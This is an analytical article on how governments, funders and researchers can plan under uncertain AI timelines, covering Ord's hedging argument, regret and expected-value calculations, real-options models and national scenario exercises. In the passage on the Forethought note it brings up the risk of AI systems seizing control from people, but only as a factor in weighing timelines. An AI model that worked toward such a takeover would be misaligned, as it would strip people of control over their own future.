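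Ord warns governments against two mistakes. The first is to choose whichever date suits existing policy, as a minister might on hearing that AGI could arrive next year or in fifty years. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The second is to wait until experts agree. Ord thinks the uncertainty will probably last until events are already under way, when only crude emergency measures will be possible. He may underrate how much can be learned beforehand, since METR's assessment of Anthropic moved several forecasts within weeks, though the revised forecasts still spanned many years.

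He wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge by preparing more for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because it would come "while we are least prepared". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a common argument for this, that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. On Kokotajlo's figures, AI has a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, so a precaution that helps only in that case is worth taking if it would then prevent losses of more than 3.6 times its cost (1 ÷ 0.28). Sarma and colleagues also note that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

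A late arrival calls for different preparations, because the world will have changed. Ord imagines transformative AI arriving in 2035. By then, today's leading companies may have gone bankrupt, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI regulation. Ord therefore favours plans that don't depend on today's politicians and companies. He also wants people to avoid statements that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for ten years. He expects the title of *AI 2027* to cause some loss of credibility in 2027.

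### What a five-year project is worth

Ord's example of slow work is a book, which he expects to take about five years from planning to influencing people. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time. If the book is worthless when AI arrives first and otherwise keeps its full value, this risk lowers its expected value by about 20%.

To compare this with a quick project, let the quick project be worth 1 and the book be worth V if it is in time. The book is the better choice when:

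0.8 × V > 1, so V > 1.25

The book therefore needs to do only 25% more good than the quick project. Ord adds that work on AI safety and governance may be worth more now than later, because few people are doing it. If that makes the quick project worth three times as much, V must exceed 3 ÷ 0.8, or 3.75. The result depends heavily on the forecast, and on Kokotajlo's from early 2026, a five-year project would have had slightly less than a 50% chance of finishing in time.

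| Chance of finishing in time | Payoff needed to beat a quick project | Payoff needed if early work is worth three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 25% | 4 | 12 |

The last column assumes that early work is worth three times as much whenever AI arrives. Some people think it has this extra value only if AI arrives soon, because then there will be no time for others to join in. On that view and Ord's forecast, the quick project would be worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and the book would need a payoff of only 1.75 to match it. This difference may explain some disagreements between people who all say that early work is "three times as valuable".

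Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time once they account for AI timelines. He reasons that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He also gives examples of projects that took years to grow. In 2009, he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which now has more than 10,000 members who pledge to donate part of their income. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, and hundreds of people now work in it.

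These examples show that slow projects can be very valuable, but Ord chose ones that succeeded. Most new organisations and fields stay small, so V should be an average that includes the failures. If a project has a one in ten chance of being worth 30 and is otherwise worth nothing, its V is 3. That beats the quick project on Ord's forecast, but not if early work is worth three times as much in every case.

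Unfinished work may also keep some of its value. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could use even a very incomplete research agenda to direct future AIs that do research, and so depend less on the AIs' own judgement of what matters. If an unfinished project keeps 30% of its full payoff, a project with an even chance of finishing is worth 65% of that payoff on average instead of 50%, and the payoff it needs falls from 2 to about 1.5. The argument applies much better to research than to a half-written book or a half-built organisation, and it holds only if people can trust AI to continue the work.

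### Regret and expected value

Ord accepts a one in five chance that he would regret starting a book. He still doesn't think this is a good reason not to write one, because it reduces the expected value by only a fifth. People often confuse avoiding regret with maximising expected value, and the two can lead to different choices.

Take a book that is worth 1.5 if it is in time:

| | AI arrives within five years (20%) | AI arrives later (80%) | Expected value |
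|---|---|---|---|
| Quick project | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Book | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The book has the higher expected value, but the quick project is the better choice under a rule called minimax regret. Regret is the difference between what someone gets and the best they could have got had they known the date, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The book's largest regret is 1, if AI arrives early, and the quick project's is 0.5, if AI arrives late.

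Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, so it would favour the quick project even if the chance of early AI were only 1%, and any book worth more than 2 even if AI were almost certain to come first. This is a serious fault when people have reasonable probabilities, but less serious when they can't agree on any.

The rule also tends to favour compromise. If someone could divide their time and get a proportional share of each payoff, they would minimise their largest regret by spending a third of their time on the book. An individual usually can't do this, because a third of a book is worth very little, but a funder with many grants can.

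In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Gan uses minimax regret for a related problem. A regulator must divide an AI company's compute among safety research, research on more capable AI, and customers before anyone knows how well safety research works. In the cases Gan tested, fixing the shares in advance does almost as well as choosing them once this is known, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable.

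Gan also finds that taking compute from customers and spending more of it on safety early on works well under very different beliefs about the danger. If the chance of catastrophe would otherwise be 75%, this plan cuts it to 51%, and if it would be 25%, the plan cuts it to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best tested plan that also slows research on more capable AI. People who disagree about the risk could therefore support the same policy. These figures come from a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. The model helps with planning under uncertainty about safety research, but it is of little help with uncertainty about the date because Gan assumes that a period of rapid progress, lasting 18 months at full speed, has already begun.

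### The case for concentrating on an early arrival

Some people who accept Ord's wide distribution still think that most people working on AI risk should concentrate on short timelines. They argue that this work has more leverage, meaning that the same effort makes more difference. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) reports two of their main reasons: short timelines are more neglected, and "AI takeover risk is higher given short timelines", where a takeover means AI systems seizing control from people. If AI arrives in 2028, few governments will have had time to act, and each person already working on the problem will matter more than if it arrives in 2045, when thousands of others will probably have joined in.

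Planning for an early arrival has two further advantages. People can already guess which companies would build the AI, roughly what methods those companies would use and which politicians would be in charge, so they can design measures to fit. Much of this work will also still be useful if transformative AI arrives late, and someone who has spent three years on it can then switch to slower projects. Someone who spent those years preparing for 2045 would have no time left to change plans if AI arrived in 2028.

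Leverage can change a plan a lot. The following example multiplies Kokotajlo's probabilities by invented figures for leverage to find how much each period matters.

| Presidential term | Probability | Assumed leverage | Share of total importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 28% | 3 | 60% |
| Next | 35% | 1 | 25% |
| The one after that | 13% | 1 | 9% |
| Later | 24% | 1/3 | 6% |

With equal leverage, the current term would deserve 28% of the attention. With these weights it deserves 60%, although the forecast itself hasn't changed.

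Ord agrees that the world at large does too little to prepare for early AI, but he believes that people who already specialise in AI risk hedge strongly against an early arrival, and may even be betting on one. He sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones, though he says he doesn't know how the effort is divided. Long timelines also offer some leverage, because an organisation or research field has more years to grow.

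The Forethought note argues that the best date to plan for depends on what people are working on and what they have to offer. It considers three dates by which AI could fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably have the most leverage over the risk of AI takeover if the date is early. Funders have more leverage if it is around 2035, because money takes time to produce trained people and good projects. For work on making the future better in other ways, such as preventing a small group from seizing power, the note tentatively favours timelines of more than ten years, because this work matters only if people avoid an AI takeover, and they are more likely to do so with longer to prepare.

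The note also points out that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future is otherwise likely to go well, which both sides often miss. Two people estimated the value of a future without a takeover. One put it 29% higher if the date is 2035 than if it is 2027, and the other put it 54% higher, mainly because a very fast transition could concentrate power in a few hands. By these estimates, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline. Both rated 2045 lower than 2035, partly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

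Many of the inputs are guesses, and the note warns that the same people might have ranked the short timeline first on another day. A threefold advantage in reducing risk would easily outweigh a 54% difference, so the most important open question is how large the advantage of early work is. Nobody has measured it. It is also unclear how well short-timeline work transfers if AI is late. For example, advice to officials who will have left office by 2035 may transfer badly. A company that believes AGI is close may also use that belief to justify racing to build it first.

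### Dividing the work

Ord's advice is partly for individuals but mostly for the community as a whole. A funder who wants to do as much good as possible has a reason to split money between work suited to short and long timelines, even without fear of regret, because the first grants in an area usually do more good than later ones.

Imagine two kinds of work, one that is useful only if AI arrives within five years and one that is useful only if it arrives later. If each doubling of spending on either kind adds the same amount of value, the funder should maximise:

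0.2 × ln(x) + 0.8 × ln(1 − x)

Here x is the share spent on the early scenario. The best value is x = 0.2, the same as the probability. If early work is three times as valuable, the 0.2 in the formula becomes 0.6 and the best share rises to 0.6 ÷ 1.4, or 43%. Even then, more than half of the money should go to work on later dates. This is hedging in Ord's sense, because the early scenario gets more than its probability alone would suggest but not all of the money.

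The people doing this work don't have to divide their own time in the same way. In a year, an engineer at an AI company might produce three units of quick work or one of slow work, and a student the reverse. Together they would produce two units of each kind if both split the year equally, but three of each if both did only what they are best at, even though they share the same forecast.

In the Forethought note's examples, detailed plans that use existing safety methods are most valuable if the date is early, while outreach to school pupils, support for candidates for state or junior national offices, and helping to build AI safety research in China need more time. The choice between these should also depend on what others are already doing, which is hard to judge because, as Ord says, nobody can see the whole portfolio of work.

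### When it pays to wait

A decision that is expensive and hard to reverse may also be worth postponing because new information could show it to be a mistake. Economists call the chance to postpone a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its owner the right to buy or sell something later.

In *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, Gries and Naudé (2022) applied this idea to a company trying to build AGI. The company spends a fixed amount, C, on research each year. At any time it can keep working, or launch what it has and earn a profit of Y a year. Y changes in sudden jumps, up after a breakthrough and down after a backlash, such as the fall in AI investment after the critical Lighthill Report of 1973. The jumps form a compound Poisson process, a Poisson process whose events also vary randomly in size.

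With an interest rate of r, the company's investment after T years is:

I = C × (exp(rT) − 1) ÷ r

Spending $1 billion a year for 20 years at 5% interest comes to about $34 billion. The company should launch when its yearly profit would reach:

Y* = β/(β − 1) × k × I

Here k is the interest rate adjusted for the jumps in profit that the company expects after the launch. If k is 5%, a profit of $1.7 billion a year would cover the investment. The factor β/(β − 1) is always more than 1, because launching means giving up the chance of something better. β depends on the pattern of jumps. If β is 2, the company should wait until it could earn twice as much, about $3.4 billion a year.

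How long this takes depends on the average upward drift of Y:

drift = jumps per year × (share that are breakthroughs × their average size − share that are backlashes × their average size)

If a jump occurs every five years, and 60% of jumps are breakthroughs with an average size of 0.5 while the rest are backlashes with an average size of 0.25, the drift is 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.04 a year. If the backlashes averaged 0.75, the drift would be zero and the expected time to launch would be infinite. More frequent jumps can bring the launch forward or delay it, because they increase the drift if breakthroughs outweigh backlashes but also change β, which moves the threshold.

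Gries and Naudé conclude that AGI will probably take too long and cost too much for most private firms, leaving its development to governments and a few very large companies. This has been partly right. Google is among the leaders, but so are OpenAI and Anthropic, which started small and raised enormous sums from investors. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the equations alone, since they didn't estimate the size or frequency of the jumps from data.

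In their model, better prospects after the launch can lead a company to release a first prototype early, perhaps before it is safe. A government could therefore persuade the company to wait by making profits depend on safety.

The model also helps to show when Ord's warning against delay applies. The company in the model can safely wait because it chooses when to launch. A government that waits for better evidence about AGI has much less control over when AGI arrives. Delay makes sense for measures that are expensive, hard to reverse and quick to put in place. It makes much less sense for training specialists or founding an inspection agency, which take years and are easy to reverse.

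### Standing readiness, triggers and reaction time

The best plan also depends on which view of breakthroughs is right. If they arrive at random at a known rate, a decade without one doesn't change the chance of one in the next year. With a mean wait of 15 years, that chance is about 6.5% every year, and there is roughly an even chance that ten years pass without a breakthrough. A precaution that costs $1 billion a year is worth keeping if it would save more than $15.5 billion when the breakthrough comes, and this is still true after ten years in which nobody needed it. Fire brigades are funded on the same reasoning, but a government may be tempted to cut the precaution's budget after a decade without a breakthrough.

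If the rate is unknown, years without a breakthrough are evidence that it is low, so a government could gradually spend less. But those years are a reason to hurry if the rate is rising because AI speeds up research. For some of the earlier examples, the table shows the chance that a measure that takes two years to set up will be ready before the breakthrough.

| Arrival rate | Start now | Start after four quiet years | Start after six quiet years |
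|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1/15 per year | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Unknown, with nine years of waiting so far | 82% | 87% | 88% |
| Starts at 1/15 and doubles every two years | 83% | 46% | 21% |

A government that starts now gets nearly the same result in all three rows, so it doesn't have to know which model is right. Waiting six years does no harm in two of the cases but great harm in the third, so starting early is better on these figures.

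On the maturation view, a government should track the preconditions and decide beforehand what it will do when they reach a given level. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers, such as AI that can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners should revise the assumptions behind their long-timeline scenarios. They would base other actions on other evidence. Job programmes, for example, can respond to changes in the labour market, while investment in innovation should continue whatever the timeline.

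A trigger has to leave enough time to act. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete in about half of attempts rose from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. If a government wanted new security rules in force by the time AI could do a month's work (160 hours), and the rules took 18 months to prepare, it would have to start six doublings earlier, when AI could do 2.5-hour tasks. On this trend, AI reached 2.5 hours in the summer of 2025.

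At the same pace, task length would grow about sixteenfold between two annual reports. Sarma and colleagues therefore warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s. They want planners to follow several indicators in real time, including how much AI helps with AI research. Companies are best placed to measure this, but each may hesitate to share its figures while its rivals keep theirs secret.

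Triggers work less well for conceptual breakthroughs than for AI abilities, because a new idea can look modest at first, as the transformer did. Triggers based on what AI can do would catch such an idea only later, through its effects, so they can't fully replace staying prepared at all times.

### How governments have planned so far

The Government Office for Science published its AI scenarios in June 2026 to give British departments a common basis for planning. They follow three paths to 2030. In the first, progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In the second, progress continues and AI matches most people at most of these tasks. In the third, progress takes off and AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them. Combining these paths with different assumptions about jobs, security and international cooperation gives five scenarios. A department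 could, for instance, check whether a retraining scheme would work both in "Slow Burn", where AI displaces workers only in certain sectors, and in "Transformation Economy", where it displaces people from most tasks.

The office deliberately gives no probabilities for its scenarios. This keeps departments from arguing about forecasts and helps them find the weak points in a policy. But it doesn't help them decide how much to spend on each scenario, and a minister can still make the mistake Ord describes and pick the most comfortable one. The scenarios also stop at 2030, so departments need something else for the later dates that many experts expect.

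In the United States, Congress required the Secretary of Defense to establish a steering committee of senior defence officials on advanced AI by April 1, 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*). Its duties include forecasting AI development, assessing adversaries' progress and planning for AGI, according to Lawfare. When the arrival rate is rising, a committee that keeps revising its forecasts works better than a single report, provided that it meets often enough. But the law ends this committee at the end of 2027, so planning for later dates will need another body.

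Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day scenario exercise in spring 2025 with CIGI, a Canadian think tank. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, CIGI recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, because these are becoming more plausible and could arrive soon. CIGI calls the findings preliminary. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, published by RAND Europe, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) consider it plausible that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier. In a proposal that is not yet a government plan, they ask the president of the European Commission to commission an AGI preparedness study with the authority of Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness.

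Some institutions have looked for measures that would be useful whatever the date. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay from Google DeepMind, compare eleven economic policies, partly on how well they would last across different scenarios. Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, draws on 26 RAND games in which participants responded to severe economic disruption from advanced AI. The participants identified the capabilities and ready-made plans they thought a government would need beforehand. A government can prepare such plans without knowing the year, so they come close to the constant readiness that random arrival requires. However, the plans reflect what participants believed would help, and a government would have to rehearse them to find out whether they work.
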